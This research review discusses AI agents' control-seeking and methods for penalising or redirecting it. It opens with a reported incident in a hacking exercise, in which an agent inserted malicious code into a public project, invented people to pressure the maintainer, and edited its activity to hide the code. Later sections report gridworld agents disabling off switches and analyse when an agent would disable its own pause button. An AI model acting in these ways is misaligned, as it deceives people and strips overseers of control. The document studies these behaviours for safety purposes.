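In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are not a reliable estimate of how often either model would behave this way, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind.

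In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence in a difficult task. The agents were trying to solve the exercise, and none tried to break out of the isolated test environment or attack AISI's own systems. An agent that wanted control for its own sake would have had reason to try both, if it thought it could succeed. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such incidents "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The term suits an agent that pursues what someone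 asked for by means they did not want.

Misunderstanding is a better explanation here than at Hugging Face. In a number of runs, AISI had set up the prompt incorrectly, so the agent believed it could solve the exercise only by going outside the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people. AISI does not know when, or whether, the agent realised that the people it was deceiving were real. If it thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, it may have seen the deception as part of the exercise too.

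But faulty prompts cannot be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise as intended. They did not need the extra control to succeed in those runs, but they may have predicted that it would help, or found the intended route harder.

Both incidents happened in hacking tests, where agents are supposed to gain access to other systems. A drive for control would be easier to recognise in agents doing ordinary work, such as booking flights, where login details for an unrelated server are of no use. If such an agent collected them anyway and kept them after booking the flight, neither the task nor a misunderstanding would convincingly explain its behaviour.

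Evaluators could investigate why agents hack by changing one condition at a time in a sealed copy of the test. They could give every agent a task it can solve, state the limits clearly, or tell the agents truthfully how the scorer works. If agents stopped gathering access once they had an easy way to pass, that would suggest they sought access as a means of passing. If they stopped only when the limits were clearer, misunderstanding would be the better explanation. Agents that kept gathering access under all three conditions would be the strongest candidates for seeking control as an end in itself.

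Changing the prompt does not show how training produced the behaviour. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the cause. At Hugging Face, about 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI has since deactivated and closed to researchers, and METR could not question it. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available for experiments, but it accounted for only about 5% of the attacking agents, so its results might not apply to the rest.

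## Penalising an agent for changing how much it can do

If agents may gather too much control, designers could subtract empowerment from the reward. A delivery robot would then gain reward for each parcel it delivers and lose a little for each bit of empowerment it holds, which should discourage it from collecting keys it doesn't need. But other researchers want to reward empowerment as a safeguard, because an agent with little control can't get itself out of trouble.

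In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrate the penalty with a cleaning robot. They would prefer it not to carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it never means to use the water there. A penalty for empowerment applies before any water spills, unlike a penalty for damage, because the bucket lets the robot bring about more outcomes.

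### Why less empowerment can be worse

Amodei and colleagues conclude that the idea of penalising empowerment would not quite work as written. Their main objection is that empowerment is counted in bits, which do not measure how much is at stake. A button that cuts the electricity to a million homes gives an agent one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. A desk lamp's switch also gives it one bit, so a penalty that kept the agent away from the button would also keep it away from the lamp.

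The measure can also be high when little is at stake. Suppose a bystander writes down everything the agent does, and the calculation includes these notes. Every sequence of actions then counts as a separate outcome, as it does when a robot's sensors record its own commands, so the notes would increase the agent's penalty.

The last objection is that an agent may destroy something to remove its own option of destroying it. Suppose a robot beside a vase can stay, go left, go right or break the vase. Those four outcomes give it 2 bits. Once the vase is broken, it has three outcomes left, or 1.58 bits, so breaking the vase reduces the penalty by 0.42 bits for every later step the robot spends there.

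Empowerment also has technical problems. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) object in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* that it depends too much on how the designer encodes the agent's actions. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that empowerment can jump when the horizon changes, since one more step may let the agent reach a new switch.

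A general penalty would also interfere with the task, since a robot with no influence over where a parcel ends up can't deliver it. Designers could exempt the parcel and penalise control over everything else, but they would then have to list what each task requires. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) suggests minimising only the irreversible or "destructive" component of empowerment, so that the penalty depends on what the agent's actions make impossible rather than on how much it can do.

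### Penalising lost possibilities

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

task reward − β × *d*(*s*; *b*)

Here *s* is the agent's current state, *b* is a *baseline* state to compare it with, *d* measures how far *s* deviates from *b*, and β sets the weight of the penalty. An agent crossing a room should walk around a vase, because breaking it would save only a moment. It should still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

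The simplest choice for *d* is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. With this measure, any irreversible action incurs the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking ninety-nine more. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose *relative reachability*:

*d*(*s*; *b*) = average over all states *x* of max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

*R*(*s*; *x*) is the reachability of *x* from *s*. In the simplest version, for a predictable world, it is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it can't. In a discounted version, it is lower for states that take longer to reach.

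Suppose a room has ten possible arrangements, all reachable from the baseline. If the robot pushes a box into a corner and can then reach only four, the penalty is 6/10. If it pushes the box along the wall and can still reach nine, the penalty is 1/10.

Relative reachability also penalises some changes that a penalty on lost empowerment would miss. Suppose nine of the ten arrangements are reachable, and the robot's action makes one of them unreachable but makes the tenth reachable. Its empowerment is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, before and after. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/10, because it counts the lost arrangement and doesn't offset it with the new one.

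Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small gridworld where the shortest path to the goal involved pushing a box into a corner. Scores ran from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the best possible behaviour. Agents with the simple measure scored 0 whichever baseline they used, while agents with relative reachability scored close to 1.

#### What to compare with

The choice of baseline turned out to matter as much as the measure:

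| Baseline | The agent compares its state with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state in which it began | It prevents changes that would happen anyway |
| Inaction | The state if it had never acted | It undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The state if it had skipped only its last action | It misses delayed effects unless it also simulates the future |

One test world was a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carried a dish to a hungry customer. The agent had to reach a goal square and could get there just as quickly without touching the dish. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent with a relative reachability penalty took the sushi off the belt, because if the customer ate it, the agent could no longer reach any state in which the dish still existed. This agent scored 0, whereas an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

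In another environment, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off the belt. With the inaction baseline and discounted reachability, it saved the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent was penalised for as long as the vase stayed intact. Stepwise inaction avoided both failures because it penalises each action only once, when the agent takes it. Later work still uses this baseline, for instance *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025).

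### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Relative reachability requires a comparison between every pair of states, which is practical only in tiny worlds. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals. In a simple form, the agent's reward is

*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × average over *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

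*R* is the reward for the task, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent never has to pursue these goals, which serve only to measure what it could do.

Suppose there is one auxiliary goal, and disabling an off switch would raise its value from 0.6 to 0.9. The penalty is 0.3λ. If disabling the switch also brings the agent 0.2 in task reward, it leaves the switch alone at λ = 1, where it would lose 0.1 overall, but disables it at λ = 0.5, where it would gain 0.05. (The 2019 version divides the penalty by the value of doing nothing, which makes it 0.5λ here, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.)

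An action that lowered the value from 0.6 to 0.3 would also incur a penalty of 0.3λ. The method therefore preserves ability instead of minimising it. The average over goals resembles POWER, but AUP counts the change for each goal separately, so a gain for one can't cancel a loss for another.

Turner and colleagues penalise gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses, so that the penalty covers avoiding shutdown. They acknowledge that penalising gains seems odd, since nobody minds if an agent gets better at doing what people want. But if the agent is about to be switched off, doing nothing leaves it unable to achieve any auxiliary goal, and avoiding the shutdown increases its ability to achieve all of them. A penalty for losses alone would therefore not apply when it avoids shutdown. Penalising only gains would also fail, because the agent could break things or switch itself off without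 penalty.

#### Five small tests

Turner and colleagues compared versions of the method in five gridworlds. "Yes" means the agent achieved the best available outcome.

| Agent | Keeps box out of corner | Avoids bumping into person | Leaves off switch alone | Does not undo its work | Does not interfere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without simulated futures | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
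| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In the off-switch test, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so the best outcome was for it to leave the task unfinished. The method used 30 random auxiliary goals by default, but five were enough in the box test. That supports the idea behind the method, that damage tends to affect many goals at once, including the one the designers meant but failed to write down.

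The table is weaker evidence that AUP is better than relative reachability, because Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains too. Krakovna and colleagues also found, in their own off-switch test with the inaction baseline, that under both measures agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change did not.

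#### Does this resolve the conflict?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) partly resolves the conflict between rewarding and penalising empowerment, because it penalises an agent for both losing and gaining ability. This discourages the agent from trapping itself, the concern behind rewarding empowerment, and from grabbing new powers, the concern behind penalising it. The agent can no longer escape a penalty by breaking the vase, because the resulting loss of ability is also penalised.

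But the method doesn't specify how much control an agent should have. If an agent already holds an administrator's password that it should never have received, the method penalises giving it up voluntarily as much as acquiring it. The penalty gives the agent no reason to resist if a person revokes the password, because that loss would occur even if the agent did nothing. The people in charge therefore have to correct the starting level of control themselves.

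Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising an agent for gaining abilities can impede useful changes more than penalising it for losing them. For example, a robot that repaired a broken lift would be penalised for all the new things it could do with a working lift.

### Tests in larger worlds

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours. A small disturbance can spread and destroy a pattern many steps later. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained agents to build or remove certain patterns. Green cells lay in the way but had no effect on the reward. The side-effect score measured how much the green cells at the end differed from how they would have been without the agent.

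SafeLife has billions of states, so random goals of the earlier kind would have been too hard to learn. Instead, the agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward, although nobody had chosen what it should represent.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
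|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder penalty for any change to the grid limited side effects at least about as well as AUP in the three tasks where nothing appeared at random. But it usually reduced the agent's task reward, and in the task where cells did appear at random, the agent mostly wandered about and earned nothing. AUP's advantage was that it let the agent move things it could put back.

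In the gridworlds, more auxiliary goals had reduced side effects, but in SafeLife four or eight worked worse than one, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that the values of different goals rise and fall together. That would explain why one goal is enough, but not why eight are worse. The method is also sensitive to λ, the weight on the penalty, and at high values the SafeLife agent stopped moving altogether.

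SafeLife measures damage to patterns and has no off switch or keys to collect, so these results provide little evidence about control-seeking. It is also unclear what the agents learned. Turner later added a note to a blog post, also called *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, that his doubts about reward functions apply to this work too. The agents may have learned only to leave green cells alone, which might not carry over to a setting where the fragile things look different.

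#### Language-model agents

No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have penalised a large language model agent for changing what it could achieve. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly used evaluations to study these agents' risky actions. Others have built external guards, one of which blocks actions that are hard to reverse.

Two recent experiments tested related penalties. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, borrowed the form of AUP's penalty and cut ethical violations in a text game from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing the reward, but their penalty compared other models' scores for each action and did not measure the agent's abilities. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could do one another favours, some of which harmed an absent team. A penalty for this harm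 reduced the share of favours that were harmful from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the rate of favours from 77.5% to 70.5%. The researchers had specified the harm in advance, which AUP is supposed to make unnecessary.

Applying AUP itself would require estimating how well the agent could pursue many other goals after every possible command. It would also require defining what counts as doing nothing, and for an agent halfway through moving a company's database, stopping could be the most destructive option.

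### Where the penalty fails

An agent can gain control with almost no penalty if it already had the opportunity. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the agent has two steps to disable an off switch, and an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. If the agent does nothing in the first step, it can still disable the switch in the second, so disabling it at once hardly changes the agent's calculated ability to stay on. The penalty for doing so is 1. If the comparison were with actually being shut down, the penalty would be 250 at the discount rate used in their gridworld tests.

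AUP solves this by simulating several steps of doing nothing after each option. By the end of the simulation, the agent that waited is off, so the difference becomes large. This is why AUP passed the off-switch test in the table and the version without simulated futures failed.

Simulation doesn't help when the opportunity stays open. Suppose an auxiliary goal is worth 1 once a robot reaches a server room three steps away, and each step of delay reduces this by 0.4%, as in the gridworlds. The goal's value is 0.988 if the robot sets off now and 0.984 if it waits a step. The penalty is therefore about 0.004λ for each step towards the room and 0.012λ for the whole trip. Simulating a wait doesn't change this, because the room stays three steps away. AUP barely distinguishes a robot that could easily enter the server room from one that is already inside, a difference that would matter to the servers'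 owners.

A bad baseline can make the penalty favour the wrong action. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where the baseline of doing nothing leads to a crash. An agent penalised only for losses could spill coffee over the seats without penalty, since a crash would have been worse. Penalising gains as well can make this worse. If the auxiliary value is 0 after a crash, 0.8 after steering safely and 0.7 after steering safely but spilling the coffee, the penalties are 0, 0.8λ and 0.7λ. Spilling the coffee therefore lowers the penalty by 0.1λ, and crashing avoids it entirely. A safer baseline, such as following the road, would solve the problem for this car, but someone would have to define one for each kind of task.

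The auxiliary goals can also fail to capture important side effects. If they all concern the positions of boxes, breaking a vase changes none of their values. Even a goal that covers the right thing may carry too little weight. Suppose one of ten auxiliary goals depends on the electricity supply, and permanently cutting off a million homes lowers its value from 1 to 0. The average change across the ten goals is 0.1, the same as for moving a cabinet in a way that lowers all ten values by 0.1.

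If the agent can restore the power whenever it likes, the penalty is even smaller. Cutting the supply then barely affects what the agent could attain, and leaving it off counts as doing nothing, which is not penalised. The agent could leave a million homes without power for a week with almost no penalty. The objection that bits do not measure stakes therefore applies to AUP too, unless the designers choose goals and weights that reflect the stakes.

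The penalty also depends on whose abilities it measures. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the options AUP protects are the agent's own. If a stair-climbing robot carries a wheelchair ramp down to the basement, a person who needs the ramp can no longer get into the building. The robot's own abilities hardly change, because it can bring the ramp back at any time.

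## Making people's control the agent's objective

A robot that valued the wheelchair user's options would have left the ramp where it was. Several research groups have built assistants on this principle, rewarding them for raising *human empowerment*. The aim is for the assistant to help a person without having to work out what she wants. Human empowerment is one of the three quantities that Salge and Polani proposed as replacements for Asimov's Three Laws.

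The main alternative is *goal inference*, in which an assistant watches what a person does, guesses her goal and helps her reach it. *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compares this with raising the person's empowerment, using the example of a robot that operates four doors. A person wants to go through door C. If the robot wrongly infers that she wants B, it opens only B and she can't get through C. If it acts to raise her empowerment, it opens both B and C. It leaves door A shut because she would not fit through it, and door D because it leads to the same place as C.

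### Clearing a path

Du and colleagues train the assistant on the reward

general reward + *c* × the person's empowerment

The general reward covers things that matter whatever her goal is, such as avoiding collisions, and *c* sets the weight on empowerment.

In their first test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in a corner or in the centre of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know which cell she wanted to reach. It estimated her empowerment by simulating 1,000 futures and counting the distinct results. The table shows the share of trials in which she reached her goal, with the average number of steps in brackets.

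| Assistant | Person in corner | Person in centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidate goals without the right one | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Human empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the cell she wanted. She then waited beside it, which told the assistant nothing new, so the block stayed there until time ran out. With the empowerment-driven assistant she always succeeded but took more steps. (The averages leave out failed trials, which flatters goal inference in the rows with many failures.)

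The second test used human players in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could change the player's commands but had no information about the landing site. Calculating empowerment would have been too slow, so the researchers instead simulated ten random trajectories from each state and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied. Twenty people each played 50 rounds with a copilot that received a bonus for greater variation and 50 with one that didn't. They landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the bonus and 17% without it.

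Players agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control over the lander higher (4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the copilot steadied the lander but left them less control over the side thrusters.

The stand-in measures what the lander could do, regardless of who is steering it. A copilot that ignored the player would earn the same bonus in the same state, so the result is better evidence for steadying the lander than for human empowerment as an objective. A lander can reach more places from the air than from the ground, and when *c* was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which prevented the player from landing as they wanted to.

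### Rewarding the effect of people's own actions

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use an objective that depends on what the person does. The assistant maximises her effective empowerment over time:

*E* = average of Σ γ^*t* *I*(*A*ₜ; *S*⁺ | *s*ₜ)

*A*ₜ is the person's action at step *t*, *S*⁺ is the state a random number of steps later, and γ makes later steps count for less. Because the sum includes future steps, the assistant has a reason to set up situations where the person's actions will matter.

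To estimate this, they compare two scores, one that takes the person's action into account and one that doesn't. The assistant's reward is the difference between them, which is larger when the person's action makes the outcome easier to recognise. Song and colleagues later applied the same comparison to language-model agents.

On grids with two blocks, this assistant did about as well as Du and colleagues' method, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks it did much better, and the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested both in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, with a program that imitated human players as the partner:

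| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the partner's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one scene, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was already nearly full. It followed the partner's lead instead of finishing the dish that was closest to done. In the cramped room, the older method scored less than a tenth of what random help did, which shows how much a poor estimate can reduce performance.

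The researchers also prove that, averaged over all the goals a person might have, her reward is at least (*e*/β) × √*E*, where *E* is effective empowerment, *e* is about 2.718 and β describes how consistently she picks the better action. The proof assumes that her possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, that she can eventually reach any state, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. Raising *E* raises this minimum, but her actual reward can still fall as long as it stays above the minimum. People's goals are also far from evenly spread, so an assistant might do well on the average but serve someone badly, for example by giving her ten new ways to arrange her furniture while blocking her way to the front door.

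### Leaving decisions to a programmer

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that complete a programmer's code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then spend time fixing the part based on a wrong assumption. The researchers want the assistant to write the predictable code and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

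Their method makes training examples from finished programs:

1. Cut a program off at a random point.
2. Have a language model calculate how probable each piece of the text that follows was, given everything before it.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, and keep the longest stretch for which the product stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to produce that stretch and no more.

Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, and the threshold is 0.8. The product is 0.84 after three pieces and 0.25 after four, so the assistant learns to write three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

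A person's action cannot carry more information about the future than its own entropy, which limits how much empowerment it can give her. When her next words are easy to predict, writing them gives her little effective empowerment, and she loses little if the assistant writes them. The method identifies choices that are hard to guess. These are often consequential, but some, such as the name of a variable, may not matter. A predictable choice can also have serious consequences. If most programs delete old files at a certain point and this programmer needs to keep hers, the assistant may write the deletion for her.

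In the main simulation, another language model, Gemma 3, played the programmer on 554 competition problems. Its success rate was on average 192% higher with the empowering assistants than with conventionally fine-tuned ones. Gemma had also written the programs in the training data, so the assistants were tested with the same model whose code they had been trained on. They also beat the alternatives, though, when a different model played the programmer.

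Eighteen people then tried two assistants for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant was the same model without the extra training and was limited to 20 pieces of text per suggestion.

| | Empowering assistant | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
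| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People rejected more than 90% of each assistant's suggestions. They accepted a larger share of the empowering assistant's suggestions, but these averages imply that they accepted fewer in total, about 17 per person compared with 21 for the other assistant. The empowering assistant's suggestions were also only about half as long, and people might have preferred any assistant that interrupted them less. Comparing it with an assistant that made equally short suggestions would show how much the choice of stopping point contributed.

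Ellis and colleagues also used a threshold of about 6% with people, compared with 80% in the simulation. A suggestion of 40 pieces can meet the 6% threshold if each piece has a probability of about 93%. The assistant that people preferred therefore guessed more than the one in the simulation.

### A measure for many people

All of these assistants serve one person. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective for an agent whose actions affect a whole population. It starts from the goals each person might have, such as being in a certain room at a certain time. For each goal *g*, the agent estimates *V*(*g*), the probability that the person would reach it if she tried. This takes into account her habits, her mistakes and what she expects others to do. Her power in bits is

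*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^ζ

With ζ = 1 and a perfectly rational person, *W* is never less than her empowerment. Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2, which favours reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has a *W* of 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has a *W* of zero bits, because each outcome contributes only a quarter as much as a certain one.

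Under this measure, more options can also leave a person with less power, because she makes more mistakes when choosing from a long list. In a simple case with ζ = 2, the best number of options is about *e*^β − 1, where β again describes how reliably she chooses. For β = 3, that is about 19.

#### Favouring people with little power

The agent's score for a given moment is

*U* = −(Σ 2^(−*W*))^η

where the sum runs over all people. Someone with zero bits adds 1 to the sum, someone with one bit adds ½, and someone with ten bits adds about 0.001. Raising a person from one bit to two therefore reduces the sum by ¼, while raising another from ten bits to eleven reduces it by less than 0.0005. The agent adds up these scores over time, giving less weight to later ones. The exponent η is slightly above 1, which discourages the agent from leaving people with little power now in exchange for more later.

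Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly to protect a person's last choice between two options. If the agent takes a person from one bit to zero, the sum rises by ½. No gain for one other person who already has at least one bit can offset this increase, because that person adds at most ½ to the sum before the gain.

Under this formula, a gain for one other person can't make up for someone's loss of their last choice, but gains for enough people can. Suppose four people have one bit each, so the sum is 4 × ½, or 2. If the agent takes away one person's last choice and raises the other three to three bits each, the sum falls to 1 + 3 × ⅛, or 1.375, so the agent prefers the result.

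#### Why the agent maximises softly

The agent chooses its actions at random, with odds that favour those with better scores. In the experiment, an action with half the expected loss of another would be 32 times as likely to be chosen. The randomness is meant to let the agent explore. It is also meant as a safeguard, because the formula probably leaves out some aspects of power, and an agent that always maximised its score might ruin those. The safeguard helps most when actions have similar scores. If the formula mistakenly rates a harmful action as far better than the rest, the agent will still take it nearly every time.

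#### What the agent did

Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small grid with one robot and one simulated person, who was behind a locked door. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce a sequence of helpful steps without a stated goal. Because there was only one person, the experiment could not test the rules for weighing one person's power against another's.

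They also worked out that, in simple cases, the agent would generally divide a resource such as money equally between two people. It would ask for confirmation before carrying out an order, because asking corrects mistakes and keeps the decision open for longer. In one example, where the person makes an effective error 10% of the time, it would ask twice and then obey.

### When helping one person costs another

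An assistant that considers only its user's options may take control away from bystanders. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), using 400 randomly generated 5-by-5 grids with boxes and walls, each containing an assistant, its user and a bystander. They trained one version of the assistant to raise the user's effective empowerment and another to infer the user's goal. The table shows how often each version left the bystander with less effective empowerment than an assistant acting at random would have.

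| What the assistant could do | Raising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant that lowered the bystander's empowerment as often as it raised it would score about 50%, so the results near that figure show frequent harm to bystanders but no general tendency towards it. The 96% is much stronger evidence of such a tendency. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze him to remove it. The other assistant assumed that the bystander moved at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had already allowed for his movements and had less reason to stop them.

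In recordings of the worst cases, assistants interfered with the bystander in different ways. One empowerment-driven assistant moved onto the cell the bystander was trying to reach and stayed there. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. In a third grid, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant never let him out because freeing him would not have helped the user. This counts as disempowerment only because a random assistant would sometimes have freed him by accident.

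The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The sum weights both people equally, but other weights are possible. In a crowded building, an assistant with this objective would have to know what everyone there could do.

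Heitzig and Potham's formula would give the trapped bystander extra weight, but somebody still has to decide which people it includes. Myers and colleagues warn that a designer could easily aim their method at one individual, or change a sign so that an "assistant" reduces a political opponent's empowerment.

### Mistakes about the person

An option is worth little to someone who doesn't want it. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. The child will limit their choice of holidays, but nobody would want an assistant to stop them from becoming parents for that reason. The same problem arises whenever people commit to something, and it resembles the problem with the hovering lander.

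The assistant can also be wrong about what people are able to do. Suppose it can clear either a staircase that leads to eight rooms or a ramp that leads to four. If it assumes that a wheelchair user can climb stairs, it values the staircase at 3 bits and the ramp at 2, so it clears the staircase and she can reach no more rooms than before.

Mistakes about what people know are harder to spot. Eight unlabelled buttons that each do something different give a person 3 bits of empowerment because she can tell the results apart afterwards, even though she can't choose the one she wants. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives her 3 bits of power with labels but −3 without them, because without labels she reaches each goal only one time in eight. Their agent would also gain by labelling the buttons, since it assumes that people plan for the worst thing it has not publicly ruled out. All this depends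 on a good model of people, and Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training could produce a convenient but wrong one.

#### Changing the person

An assistant may be able to raise a person's effective empowerment more easily by changing her than by changing her surroundings, because the measure depends on how much her actions vary. If two corridors are open and she takes the left one nine times in ten, she scores 0.47 bits. If the assistant could persuade her that both are equally good, she would take each half the time and score 1 bit, even though the assistant had weakened her preference and given her no new ability.

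Channel capacity does not have this flaw, because it does not depend on what she usually does. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids it too, since it does not use her actual goals, but it rewards the agent for making her a more reliable decision-maker. The agent could do that by teaching her, which most people would welcome. It may also gain by misleading people about one another. For example, if everyone would do better by cooperating but each expects the others to cheat, the agent could make them believe that the others will cooperate. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the gap between what people expect of others and what those others do.

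### Can following people's wishes deplete their agency?

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2024) argue in *Position: Intent-aligned AI Systems Must Optimize for Agency Preservation* that it is not enough for an AI system to do what people want, even if it is truthful. They reason that AI systems can influence what people intend, so a system can satisfy someone's wishes at every step while she loses the ability to direct her own life. They conclude that designers may need to make the long-term preservation of agency, roughly people's capacity to form intentions and control what happens, a separate objective.

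For example, someone asks a navigation program for the way to work every morning, and it gives her the best route. After a few years, she can't find her way without it and no longer wants to try. She approved of every answer, so a measure of her satisfaction would miss the loss. An assistant that considered what she would later be able to do without it might sometimes let her find the way herself.

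*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, a forum post by the same researchers, makes a stronger claim. It says that developers who ignore the problem "will necessarily create AI-systems that optimize for human agency loss", and that people will increasingly fail to notice the harm. That goes further than the argument supports, which requires only that the navigation program's objective ignore the loss. Showing that such systems *optimise* for it would require evidence that their training rewards dependence, as it might if the developer earned money from every request. The 2024 paper says only that preserving agency "may be a more robust standard".

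A defender of aligning AI with people's intent could reply that most people want to keep their independence, so an assistant that fully understood their wishes would protect it. This argument works for losses that people foresee and care about. It works less well if the system has changed what they care about, which is the case that worries Mitelut and colleagues.

A more difficult objection is that people are entitled to give up abilities. Someone who hires an accountant may forget how to do her taxes and be glad of it. An assistant that insisted on preserving the skill to protect her control would override her decision, and so reduce that control. The problem gets worse if people can't detect the loss themselves, because an AI system would then have to judge when their agency was at risk. Designers could limit this by having the assistant warn people about a likely loss and let them decide,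 but a system that can shape people's intentions would also influence them through its warnings.

### Control as a means of empowering people

An agent that wants to empower people has the usual instrumental reason to gain control, since it can help more with more keys, money and computing power. Unlike an agent that maximises only its own empowerment, it also has a reason to give control away. Heitzig and Potham's robot, for example, took the key only to open the door and then cleared the doorway.

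But the agent will keep control when it calculates that people gain more that way. Heitzig and Potham expect their agent to protect its own existence and functioning. They also point out that it could become more powerful than people without aiming to. For example, if it does research and shares the results, some may be too complicated for anyone else to use.

Their analysis of stop buttons is less reassuring. If an agent has one button that pauses it and another that destroys it, and can disable both, it will generally disable the second but leave the first working, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. If it believes it is very helpful, it may disable the pause button too.

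A simplified version of their formula, with one person, one time step and η = 1, shows why. Suppose she can reach 16 goals with certainty while the robot is running and four after its destruction. A working button adds one more goal, for a total of 17. The robot compares the expected values of 2^(−*W*), where lower is better:

- With the button disabled, the value is 1/16, or 0.0625.
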